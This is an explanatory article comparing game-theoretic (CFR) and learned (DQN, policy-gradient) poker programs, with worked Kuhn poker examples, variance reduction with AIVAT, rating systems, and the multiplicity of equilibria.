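# Equal results, different strategies: comparing game-theoretic and learned players in poker and other competitive games

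## Two ways to build a poker player

Computer poker is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies poker-playing programs. It grew out of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devoted more than thirty pages to poker in the field's founding book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Researchers have since used the game as a small, exact model of situations where people must act without knowing what the other side knows.

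There are two main ways to build a strong poker program. One is to compute a policy from the rules of the game, using an algorithm whose result provably approaches an equilibrium. The other is to have the program play a very large number of hands and adjust its play toward whatever won chips. Programs of both kinds can earn the same amount, but that doesn't necessarily mean they play the same way.

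### Why hidden cards matter

In chess, both players see the whole position, so an optimal player never needs to choose at random. Some move is best even if the opponent knows it is coming. Poker is what game theorists call an imperfect-information game, because players see their own cards and all the betting but not the opposing hand. In such games, opponents can exploit a predictable player. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it, while a player who chooses at random, picking each option a third of the time, breaks even on average against anyone.

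Poker has the same structure, with betting added. If a player bets only with strong hands, the opponent can fold to every bet. If the player also bets every weak hand, the opponent can profitably call. A good player therefore bluffs sometimes, with a probability that depends on the stakes.

Hidden cards also mean that a player needs to know the opponent's policy for earlier in the hand, as well as for what comes next, to work out the best reply. For example, the best response to a bet depends on whether the opponent makes it only with kings or also with jacks. In chess, by contrast, the value of a position does not depend on how the pieces got there.

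Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is the smallest game that shows all this. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player bets one more chip or checks (passes). After a bet, the second player calls by matching the chip, or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can check or bet, and if the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

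A *policy*, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. For example, a policy for the second player in Kuhn poker might include the rule "With a jack, after a check, bet one time in three."

An *information set* is a set of game states that a player cannot tell apart. When the first player holds the queen, the opponent may hold the jack or the king. Those two deals belong to one information set, so the policy must give each action the same probability in both. Each player in Kuhn poker can hold any one of three cards and can face two betting situations with each, which makes six information sets per player and twelve in all.

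A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against a given, fixed policy. For example, the best response to an opponent who folds to every bet is to bet every hand. Schmid notes that there is always a best response that doesn't use randomness. This is because fixing the opponent's policy turns the game into a one-player problem, which has a best action at every decision point.

An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the second player calls a bet with a queen exactly one time in three. The *game value* is the average result when both players play an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of one eighteenth of a chip per hand because they have to act first.

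All the games here are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a player who follows an equilibrium policy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is. A policy's exploitability is how far it falls short of this guarantee against the opponent that does best against it.

### From three cards to fifty-two

Leduc hold'em adds a second round of betting and a shared card. The usual deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Each player receives one card, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up one public card, and the players bet again. A player whose card pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. A weak card can therefore become a winning hand when the public card is turned up. Bets have fixed sizes, and each round allows at most two raises.

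Heads-up Texas hold'em is the two-player form of the game that people play in casinos. Each player receives two private cards, then three public cards appear (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. The best combination of private and public cards wins the pot. In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size, while in no-limit hold'em a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. No-limit hold'em therefore has vastly more possible game states, as Schmid's counts show. The no-limit count is for the version that the Annual Computer Poker Competition used.

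| Game | Deck | Private cards each | Public cards | Betting rounds | Game states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 64 |
| Leduc hold'em | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9,487 |
| Limit Texas hold'em | 52 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | 52 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 × 10¹⁶⁴ |

Researchers usually report hold'em results in *mbb/g*, thousandths of a big blind won per game, where a game is one hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start the hand, and the small blind is half as large. A player who folds every hand loses 500 mbb as the small blind and 1,000 as the big blind, an average of 750 mbb/g. A program that loses more than that would do better to fold every hand. Older papers on limit hold'em use thousandths of a small bet instead, and a player who always folds loses 750 per game in that unit too.

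### Computing a policy with counterfactual regret minimization

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, and most programs that compute poker equilibria are based on it. Regret here is how many more chips a player would have won, on average, by taking a different action. CFR repeats the same steps many times, keeping a running total of regret for every action in every information set.

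Both players start with policies that choose actions at random. In the first step of each cycle, the program goes through every deal and every sequence of bets and computes what each action earns on average when both sides follow their current policies. In Kuhn poker, for example, when the first player holds the jack and bets, the opponent folds half the time and calls half the time. The bet therefore wins one chip or loses two, for an average of −0.5. A check averages −1.25, partly because the first player's random policy then calls half of the opponent's bets with a card that cannot win. The current even mixture of betting and checking averages −0.875.

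Next comes the regret for each action, which is the difference between what the action would have earned and what the current policy did earn:

regret of action = (chance of getting here) × (value of action − value of current policy)

The difference is +0.375 for the bet and −0.375 for the check. The first factor is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to this information set, assuming the player does everything possible to reach it. This assumption is why the method is called "counterfactual". *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) describes the quantity as the extra winnings from always playing to reach the information set, taking the action there and following the current policy afterwards. At the first player's opening decision, the first factor is the one-in-three chance of holding the jack, which is the same in every cycle and so doesn't affect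 the example.

The program then updates its policy to play each action in proportion to its total positive regret. Actions with negative totals get probability zero, and if no action has a positive total, it chooses at random again. Only the bet has positive regret so far, so in the second cycle the first player bets every jack. By the same arithmetic, the second player now calls every bet with a queen or a king. Betting the jack therefore loses two chips each time, while checking and then folding would lose one. This adds one chip to the regret for checking, which brings the totals to 0.375 for the bet and 0.625 for the check, so in the third cycle the first player bluffs with 37.5 per cent of jacks.

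The jack's betting rate has gone from 50 per cent to 100 to 37.5 in three cycles. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* points out that in most variants of CFR the current policy never settles down. The average of all the policies does settle down, so the last step is to average them. After three cycles the jack's average betting rate is 62.5 per cent.

The average must weight each policy by its *reach probability*, here the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead to the information set. In the second cycle, the first player bet every jack and so never faced a bet after checking one. That cycle's policy for facing such a bet should therefore have zero weight in the average. Schmid warns that averaging the probabilities in each situation without these weights is a common mistake, and that the resulting policy does not earn the average of what the individual policies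 earned.

CFR's guarantee follows from a short theorem. If both players' average regret is below a small number ε, their average policies form an equilibrium to within 2ε, meaning neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching to another policy. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the convergence rate for any finite two-player zero-sum game. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cycles, so halving it takes four times as many cycles, though CFR converges much faster in practice.

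CFR's guarantee of approaching a Nash equilibrium holds only in two-player zero-sum games where both players have low regret, conditions that people often forget. In other games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) explains. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium and offers no comparable protection. Self-play provides low regret on both sides because two regret-minimizing players train against each other. If CFR instead trains against a fixed opponent, it learns to do well against that opponent, and its strategy can be far from equilibrium. Researchers sometimes train CFR against other kinds of players, as Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) did in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, where they paired a CFR agent with a different type of learner in a version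 of Leduc with a 52-card deck.

### Solving a smaller game

CFR stores one total per action per information set. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) contrasts this with older regret methods, which need a total for every complete plan of play. In Kuhn poker, CFR needs 12 totals for each player and the older methods need 64, and the number of plans grows exponentially in larger games. But limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, far too many even for CFR on the computers that Zinkevich and colleagues had.

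Their answer was *abstraction*, which means solving a smaller version of the game and using its solution in the real one. They kept the betting rules but sorted similar hands into ten buckets in each round. The sorting used a measure based on the chance of winning, with a bonus for hands whose prospects were more uncertain. All the hands in a bucket shared one set of action probabilities, which cut the game to 5.73 × 10⁷ information sets. To save time, the program dealt one random combination of buckets per cycle instead of going through them all. It ran two billion cycles in less than fourteen days on four processors.

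The finished player therefore cannot distinguish hands that the designers grouped together, even where an expert would play them differently. No-limit hold'em adds a problem with bet sizes. A solver (a program that computes an approximate equilibrium) may have computed replies to bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips but nothing in between. When an opponent bets 12,000, the player has to treat the bet as one of those two sizes or blend its replies to both, so it misjudges the odds the pot is offering. Schmid considers abstraction mostly obsolete for this reason, now that programs can do more of their calculation during the hand. Limit hold'em no longer needs such coarse abstraction either. In 2015 researchers solved it with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero after every cycle and gives later policies more weight in the average.

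Abstraction complicates the idea that there is a single game-theoretic way to play poker, because two teams can run the same algorithm on different sets of buckets and end up with different policies for the real game.

### Learning from reward with a deep Q-network

A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns from experience through reinforcement learning, a family of techniques in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind built the first one to play video games from the pixels on the screen, and described it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

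Its central part is a neural network that takes the current situation as input and estimates a Q-value for each action. The Q-value is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. For poker, the input describes the visible cards and the betting so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) encodes a situation in Leduc hold'em as 30 numbers. The reward is the chips won or lost, which usually arrives only when the hand is over.

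During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Without these random choices, it might never correct a low estimate of a good action. Mnih and colleagues started with entirely random play (ε = 1) and lowered ε to 0.1 over the first million video frames. The agent stores each step in a *replay memory* as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation.

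Learning consists of drawing random records from that memory and correcting the network on them. For each record the program computes a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

The factor γ discounts later rewards, and if the hand has ended, the target is just the reward. The program then adjusts the network to move its estimate for the recorded action toward the target. Suppose the agent calls a bet with a queen in Kuhn poker and loses two chips. The estimate for calling moves toward −2. If the agent makes the same call in another hand and the opponent was bluffing, the estimate moves toward +2. Over many hands, it settles near the average result against the opponents the agent has met. Estimates for earlier decisions build on those for later ones, so the result of a hand gradually affects the estimates for the first bet.

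The replay memory helps stabilize training. Consecutive steps resemble one another, and an agent's choices determine what data it collects next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if moving left currently looks best, the training data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. Sampling at random from a long stretch of play reduces both problems.

Heinrich and Silver observe that DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, learns a deterministic policy, and that this is enough for single-agent problems but imperfect-information games, such as those with hidden cards, generally call for randomness. If the agent's estimates for a jack are −0.99 for betting and −1.00 for checking, it bets every jack, and a shift of two hundredths of a chip would make it check every jack. It can bluff, in the sense of raising with a weak card, but apart from leftover exploration,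 it cannot bluff one time in three with the same card after the same betting, as the second player's equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker requires.

### Policy gradient methods

Policy gradient methods also learn from reward, but their networks output action probabilities directly, so they can readily mix actions. The agent plays some hands, and the program then raises the probability of actions that earned more than expected and lowers that of the others. According to Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, the update in well-known methods of this family, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), increases the expected reward, keeps the policy from becoming too predictable (usually through a bonus for randomness), and limits how far the policy may move in one step. Because of the bonus, the method does not maximise chips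 alone. With a large bonus, an agent will keep some probability on an action that currently looks slightly worse, whereas a DQN agent would drop it.

### What each method optimises, and against whom

A DQN agent maximises its reward against its training opponent. If that opponent never changed, the ideal result is a best response, which needs no randomness. If the opponent was also learning, the replay memory holds hands against several earlier versions of it, so the agent fits its values to a moving target. A policy gradient agent usually trains against a copy of itself and maximises reward against the current copy, subject to the bonus for randomness and the limit on step size. CFR in self-play also faces a changing opponent, but it reduces regret over the whole history of play. By the theorem, low regret on both sides gives protection against opponents that neither side has met.

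A two-by-two game from Schmid shows the difference. Each player picks A or B. The first player wins 1 chip if both pick A and 4 if both pick B, and loses 2 if they differ. In equilibrium, each picks A two thirds of the time and the game is even. If each player instead responds as well as possible to the other's last choice, their choices cycle forever, and each picks A half the time. Even their average strategies are not an equilibrium, because a first player who mixes half and half loses half a chip per round to an opponent who always picks A. Policy gradient methods take smaller steps, but according to Rudolph and colleagues they too generally cycle or diverge in plain self-play, which is why the bonus for randomness matters so much for them in these games.

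So the methods have different objectives, and nothing in how they work forces them to reach the same probabilities. But they face the same cards and payoffs, and all of them penalize a policy that loses chips needlessly. Do agents built in these different ways play the same strategy when they earn the same amount?

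## What equal results mean

Researchers use "performance" for three quantities: the share of hands an agent wins, the chips it wins per hand, and its rank in a field of opponents. Two agents can score equally on one of these and very differently on another.

### Winning hands and winning chips

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets with every card, and the second player follows the equilibrium policy of calling with a king, calling with a queen one time in three and folding a jack. The six possible deals are equally likely.

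| First player's card | Second player's card | Reply to the bet | First player's chance of winning the hand | First player's average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Calls one time in three | 2/3 | 0 |
| Jack | King | Calls | 0 | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | Folds | 1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | Calls | 0 | −2 |
| King | Jack | Folds | 1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | Calls one time in three | 1 | +4/3 |

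Over the six deals, a first player who always bets wins 61 per cent of hands but loses an average of one ninth of a chip per hand. One equilibrium policy for the first player is to check every card and then, if the second player bets, call with a king, call with a queen one time in three and fold a jack. A first player using this policy wins only 46 per cent of hands but loses half as much, one eighteenth of a chip per hand. Constant betting loses more because it wins many small pots but loses bigger ones.

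The gap can be much wider in no-limit hold'em. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of agents against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates an equilibrium. An agent that bet its whole stack of 200 big blinds every hand did worst, losing 3,806 mbb/g. Such an agent wins the blinds whenever the opponent folds. If the opponent folds 95 hands in 100 and wins four of the five it calls, the all-in agent wins 96 per cent of hands but still loses about 5,300 mbb/g.

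### Why poker results are noisy

Chips per hand is the better measure, but a match gives only an estimate of it. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = σ / √n

Here n is the number of hands and σ is the standard deviation of one hand's result. In *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a no-limit program played a million hands against a copy of itself with stacks of 100 big blinds, and σ was about 13 big blinds. Deeper stacks allow bigger wins and losses. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a match of 44,852 hands between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The reported margin of error implies a σ of about 24 big blinds.

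Professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizable edge, according to Moravčík and colleagues. That is a twentieth of a big blind per hand, hundreds of times smaller than σ. For a 95 per cent margin of error of ±50 mbb/g, with σ in thousandths of a big blind, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 × σ / 50)²

hands. This comes to about 260,000 hands when σ is 13 big blinds and 885,000 when it is 24. Even then, an agent whose true edge is exactly 50 mbb/g has only an even chance of a statistically significant win. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about twice as many hands.

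Matches against people are rarely that long. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands, and Burch and colleagues describe even this result as only on the edge of significance. Its successor Libratus won by 147 mbb/g in 2017, a clear result that took 120,000 hands over 20 days.

Noise can also make unequal agents look equal. If a match has no statistically significant winner, the agents may be equal, or the match may have been too short to separate them. A claim of equality needs a margin of error small enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

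The evaluator must also decide in advance when to stop, or use a method that allows repeated checking. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated a leaderboard whose operator kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped as soon as it showed a winner. When there was no real difference, the operator still declared a winner 61 per cent of the time.

### Removing luck with AIVAT

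One way to reduce noise is duplicate poker, in which two programs play a set of hands, then swap seats and play the same cards again. If one program receives two aces, for example, its opponent gets them in the replay (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *OpenHoldem*). This balances the luck of the deal, but not the luck of the players' own random choices.

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool that Burch and colleagues introduced, deals with both. It starts with an estimate of how many chips each situation is worth. Then, for each random event in a hand, it adds a correction:

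correction = average estimated value over everything that could have happened − estimated value of what did happen

In Kuhn poker, the first player who checks every card against the same equilibrium opponent averages −1 chip with a jack, −1/3 with a queen and +7/6 with a king, or −1/18 overall. With a jack, the player always loses one chip. The correction for receiving the jack is −1/18 − (−1), or +17/18, so the corrected result is −1/18, exactly the game value. With a king, the player wins one chip or two. The correction is −11/9, so the corrected result is −2/9 or +7/9, which still averages −1/18. The remaining variation comes from the opponent's card and whether the opponent bluffs. A further correction can remove the effect of the card, but removing the effect of the bluff would require knowing how often the opponent bluffs.

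Burch and colleagues prove that the corrections average zero as long as the probabilities are right, even if the value estimates are wrong. Bad estimates leave more noise in the result, but they don't favour either player. Burch and colleagues point out that a player therefore cannot look better by adapting to the evaluation method.

AIVAT also averages the result over every hand the agent might have held, weighted by how likely the agent was to have taken the same actions with each one. It can do this because the opponent cannot see the agent's cards and so would have acted the same way whatever they were.

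All this requires the exact action probabilities of at least one player, a record of the hidden cards, and value estimates that do not depend on the hands under evaluation. In the no-limit tests by Burch and colleagues, knowing one player's policy cut σ from 13 big blinds to about 4, which reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. Reported savings vary with the quality of the estimates and with the opponents. *AV-AIVAT* reports a median factor of 54 for 15 language-model agents, and *PokerSkill* (2026), which describes a system for playing poker with language models, reports about 30.

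In the DeepStack match, AIVAT changed the overall result only slightly, from 492 mbb/g to 486, but it cut the margin of error from ±220 to ±40. It changed individual results more. By chip count, DeepStack lost to Martin Sturc by 515 mbb/g over 3,000 hands, with a margin of error of ±575. AIVAT estimated that DeepStack won by 70 mbb/g, with a margin of error of ±119.

The third requirement is to fix the value estimates before seeing the data, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) conclude in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction*. They took 10,000 hands that the six-player program Pluribus had played with professionals and fitted the value estimates to those same hands. By choosing what to optimise, they could make it appear that every player had won or that every player had lost, with very high statistical significance in both cases. They also lacked Pluribus's action probabilities,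 so they could correct only for luck in the cards. An earlier method that corrected only for the cards had a standard error of 85 mbb/g, compared with 88 for the raw chip count and 25 for the original analysis, which used the probabilities.

### A result belongs to a pair of agents

Even a perfectly precise result describes only how one agent does against one other. In the tests by Provost and colleagues, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o lost to GTO Wizard AI by 649 mbb/g. An agent that folded to every bet and otherwise checked lost by 646. The two results are almost equal, even though GPT-4o was trying to play poker and the other agent gave up almost every hand.

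Rock-paper-scissors shows how far such a tie can mislead. Let a win be worth one point and a loss cost one. Against a player who picks each option a third of the time, "always rock" wins a third of rounds, loses a third and draws a third:

(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 0) = 0

The two players are exactly level, however long they play. A third player who always picks paper tells them apart.

| Policy | Against uniform play | Against always scissors | Against always paper |
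|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A match between the first two cannot reveal the weakness of "always rock", because the uniform player never takes advantage of it.

In poker, however, some actions lose chips even against an opponent who doesn't adapt. Provost and colleagues divide errors into two types. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses chips against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that an equilibrium player sometimes takes, but taken too often or too rarely. Because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, their benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes. Two agents could therefore get the same score even if one bluffs far too often and the other hardly ever bluffs.

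A close result between two agents is therefore weak evidence that they are equally hard to exploit. In limit hold'em, where researchers can compute exploitability exactly, Moravčík and colleagues call the relationship between exploitability and head-to-head results "indiscernible".

### Rank, cycles and Elo

A ranking combines results from many pairs of agents. The most common system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that evaluators also use it for language models. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives a predicted result:

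chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise.

Elo ratings reflect wins but not their size. If each hand of Kuhn poker counted as a game, the player who acts first and bets with every card would get a higher rating than the opponent, despite losing chips to them overall.

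Rating each player with a single number also assumes that skill is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) examined a real cycle among programs for the board game Go. The cycle involved Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network, which judges positions, and the other a policy network, which suggests moves.

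| Match | First program's actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) reports that cycles also occur in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, though transitivity still seems to hold for many players.

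Elo ratings also depend on who else is in the field. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent. With ten copies of B in the field, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 per cent of the time, even though neither A nor C has changed.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to solve both problems. It treats the table of results as a game in which two people each choose an agent and score according to the odds that their agent beats the other's. The method finds an equilibrium of this game, which is usually a mixture of agents. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads weight most evenly across agents. Each agent's score is its average result against that mixture.

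Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time. The equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three score zero. Now add a second copy of C. A simple average would rank B first, because B now beats two opponents. Nash averaging splits C's third between the two copies, and all the agents still score zero.

Lanctot and colleagues object that the method discards most of the evidence and that its results depend on which agents are included. They applied a version of it to eight agents that had played 54 Atari games. The equilibrium put all its weight on four of the games, and four agents tied for first. When they added human scores and an agent that played at random, a different set of agents tied, and only one of the original four games still had any weight. They prefer to treat each game as a voter that ranks the agents. Rainbow, an improved DQN, won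 under all nine voting rules they tried on the eight agents.

Nash averaging is also limited as evidence about strategy because it gives every agent in the equilibrium mixture the same score by construction. For example, if one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, they tie for first place even though they never make the same move.

### What each kind of equality supports

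In poker, winning an equal share of hands is almost no evidence that two players are equally strong. Equal rank means only that two agents did equally well overall against a particular field, and adding another copy of an existing agent to that field can change their ranks.

Equal winnings per hand against the same opponent are better evidence, if the margin of error is small. *OpenHoldem* tested both a computed and a learned player this way. One agent copied DeepStack's method, which runs CFR during the hand, and the other learned by a modified form of PPO. Each played 100,000 hands against Slumbot, a former competition champion. After AIVAT corrections, the first won 103 mbb/g and the second 111. If the standard deviation after correction was about 4 big blinds per hand, as in the DeepStack match, the margin of error on the difference is about ±35 mbb/g. The observed gap of 8 is well within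 that margin, and a true gap of more than 50 is unlikely.

The two agents were about equally good at beating Slumbot, but they may have exploited different weaknesses in its play. Similar results against a varied set of opponents would be stronger evidence that both are equally good in general, though the two could still perform differently against an untested opponent.

It is easier to show that two policies differ than that they are the same. Agents with the same policy must earn the same on average against any opponent whose policy is fixed, so one reliable difference in average earnings against such an opponent proves that their policies differ. For example, against an opponent who always picks paper, "always rock" loses every game, while the uniform player breaks even on average.

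## How different policies can be equally good

Two policies can be the same in stricter or looser senses. The loosest is that they score equally against one opponent, which is true of many policies that play quite differently.

### Grades of sameness

In the strictest sense, two policies are the same if they give every action the same probability at every information set. A slightly looser standard ignores situations that the player's own choices rule out. Suppose two otherwise identical policies for the first player in Kuhn poker always bet a king. Each still needs a rule for facing a bet after checking a king, even though neither ever checks one. If one folds there and the other calls, an entry-by-entry comparison would show a difference, but the two would play every hand alike.

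When a situation never comes up in play, it matters whose choices rule it out. If it never comes up only because the current opponent avoids it, another opponent may bring it about, so two policies that differ only there play alike against the current opponent but perhaps not against the next one. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) uses the broader definition, which counts a probability as "non-reached" if all the players' policies together never lead to it, whoever's choices rule it out.

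An even looser standard is that both policies earn the same average score against each possible opponent. Policies that always play alike meet this standard, but policies that play differently can too. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors players may use either hand. Two players who differ only in which hand they use to make rock will score the same against every opponent.

The loosest standard is the same average against one particular opponent. "Always rock" and uniform play meet it when the opponent is uniform.

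None of these standards depends on how a program gets its probabilities. One program might read them from a table, another might compute them with a neural network, and a third might run CFR during each hand. If the probabilities are the same in every situation, an opponent cannot tell the programs apart by their actions, though one may take longer to act.

Programs can also produce the same randomness in different ways. In Kuhn poker, the second player's equilibrium policy calls a bet with the queen one time in three and, after a check, bets with the jack one time in three. A player could roll a die at each of these decisions or choose a complete plan before the deal. One time in three, the plan would be to call with the queen and bet with the jack, and otherwise it would be to do neither. Because a player holds only one card per hand, each sequence of play has the same probability under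 both methods.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that players in a finite game can always translate between choosing a whole plan at random in advance and randomizing at each decision, provided they remember everything they have seen and done. Poker programs don't always meet that condition. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) note in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* that researchers commonly build abstractions in which players forget things they knew. Suppose a forgetful player has to act twice. If the player chooses "bet twice" or "check twice" at random in advance, they never combine a bet with a check. If they instead flip a coin at each decision, without remembering the first flip, they combine them half the time.

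The theorem also covers only a single play of the game. A player who drew one plan and kept it for a thousand hands would soon reveal it to their opponents.

### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

Kuhn found every equilibrium of his game. The first player has a family of equilibrium policies, one for each number α between 0 and 1/3.

| First player's card | Opening action | If the second player bets after a check |
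|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet with probability α | Fold |
| Queen | Check | Call with probability α + 1/3 |
| King | Bet with probability 3α | Call |

The second player has only one equilibrium policy. The player always calls a bet with a king and calls a third of the time with a queen. After a check, the player always bets with a king and bets a third of the time with a jack.

The first player's probabilities depend on one another because each keeps the second player indifferent between two actions. Take a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so if p is the chance that the bettor holds the jack, calling averages

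2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

This equals −1 when p is one quarter. The first player must therefore bet the king three times as often as the jack, and since the king can't be bet more than 100% of the time, α cannot exceed 1/3. Similar reasoning determines how often the first player should call with the queen. The more often the first player bets the king, the fewer kings remain among the hands that check, which makes bluffing after a check more attractive to the second player. The first player exactly offsets this by calling more often with the queen.

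The value of α makes no difference to the first player's average result against the equilibrium opponent.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 + α |
| Jack | King | −1 − α |
| Queen | Jack | 2/3 + α |
| Queen | King | −4/3 − α |
| King | Jack | 4/3 − α |
| King | Queen | 1 + α |

The α terms cancel. The rest add up to −1/3, and dividing by six equally likely deals gives −1/18, the game value.

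The policies nevertheless bet at very different rates. The first player opens with a bet in α of the hands with a jack, none with a queen and 3α with a king, so the overall rate is (α + 3α)/3, or 4α/3. At α = 0 the first player never opens with a bet, while at α = 1/3 the rate is 44 per cent. Both policies are perfect in the sense that no opponent can make them lose more than the game value.

They also earn different amounts from opponents who make mistakes. Suppose the second player follows the equilibrium policy but wrongly calls bets with the jack. The first player then gains an extra chip each time they bet a king against a jack. That deal comes up one time in six, and the first player bets the king with probability 3α, so their average result rises to −1/18 + α/2.

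Now suppose the second player's mistake is to bet the queen after a check. The second player then loses an extra chip when the first player has checked a king and calls. The bet gains nothing against a jack, because the first player folds and loses the same single chip as without the bet. The first player's average becomes −1/18 + (1 − 3α)/6, which falls as α rises.

| Second player's policy | α = 0 | α = 1/6 | α = 1/3 |
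|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Equilibrium, but calls bets with the jack | −1/18 | +1/36 | +1/9 |
| Equilibrium, but bets the queen after a check | +1/9 | +1/36 | −1/18 |

Against either flawed opponent, the best and worst of these policies differ by a sixth of a chip per hand, three times the size of the game value. Which policy does best depends on the mistake that opponent makes.

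The second player has no such freedom. Calling with the queen less than a third of the time would let the first player profit by bluffing every jack, and calling more often would let the first player profit by betting every king. The second player's bluffing rate with the jack is also fixed, because the first player would always fold the queen against too few bluffs and always call with it against too many. Two programs that play Kuhn poker perfectly must therefore use the same strategy in the second seat, but in the first seat one may bet nearly half its hands while the other never opens with a bet.

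### Swapping and mixing equilibrium policies

Suppose two solvers find different equilibria of the same two-player zero-sum game, and one solver's policy for the first seat plays against the other's policy for the second. The first-seat policy guarantees an expected payoff of at least the game value against any opponent, and the second-seat policy holds any opponent to at most that value. The first player's expected payoff is therefore exactly the game value, and neither player can improve by changing policy, so the mismatched pair is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this property *interchangeability*.

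Players can also blend equilibrium policies. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker flips a fair coin before each hand to choose between α = 0 and α = 1/3. Each policy guarantees at least −1/18, so the blend does too. The blend is equivalent to the policy with α = 1/6, which bets a jack one sixth of the time, bets a king half the time, and calls with a queen half the time. Equilibrium policies for one seat always form a *convex set*, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member. So a player with two equilibrium policies that play differently has infinitely many.

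When a game has more than one equilibrium, the proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium does not establish which one it will approach. Two runs can therefore both succeed and end up with different policies.

### Why three players are different

With three players, equilibrium policies no longer guarantee a fixed result, and players cannot safely combine policies from different equilibria. Szafron and colleagues show this in a three-player version of Kuhn poker. The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. One player may then bet one chip, and the other two can each call or fold.

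A complete set of policies for this game consists of 48 probabilities. Ruling out obvious errors, such as calling with the lowest card or folding the highest, fixes 21 of these in any situation that play can reach. Szafron and colleagues looked for a pattern in the rest by running a version of CFR with different random seeds and examining the solutions. They then proved algebraically that a family of such policies forms equilibria.

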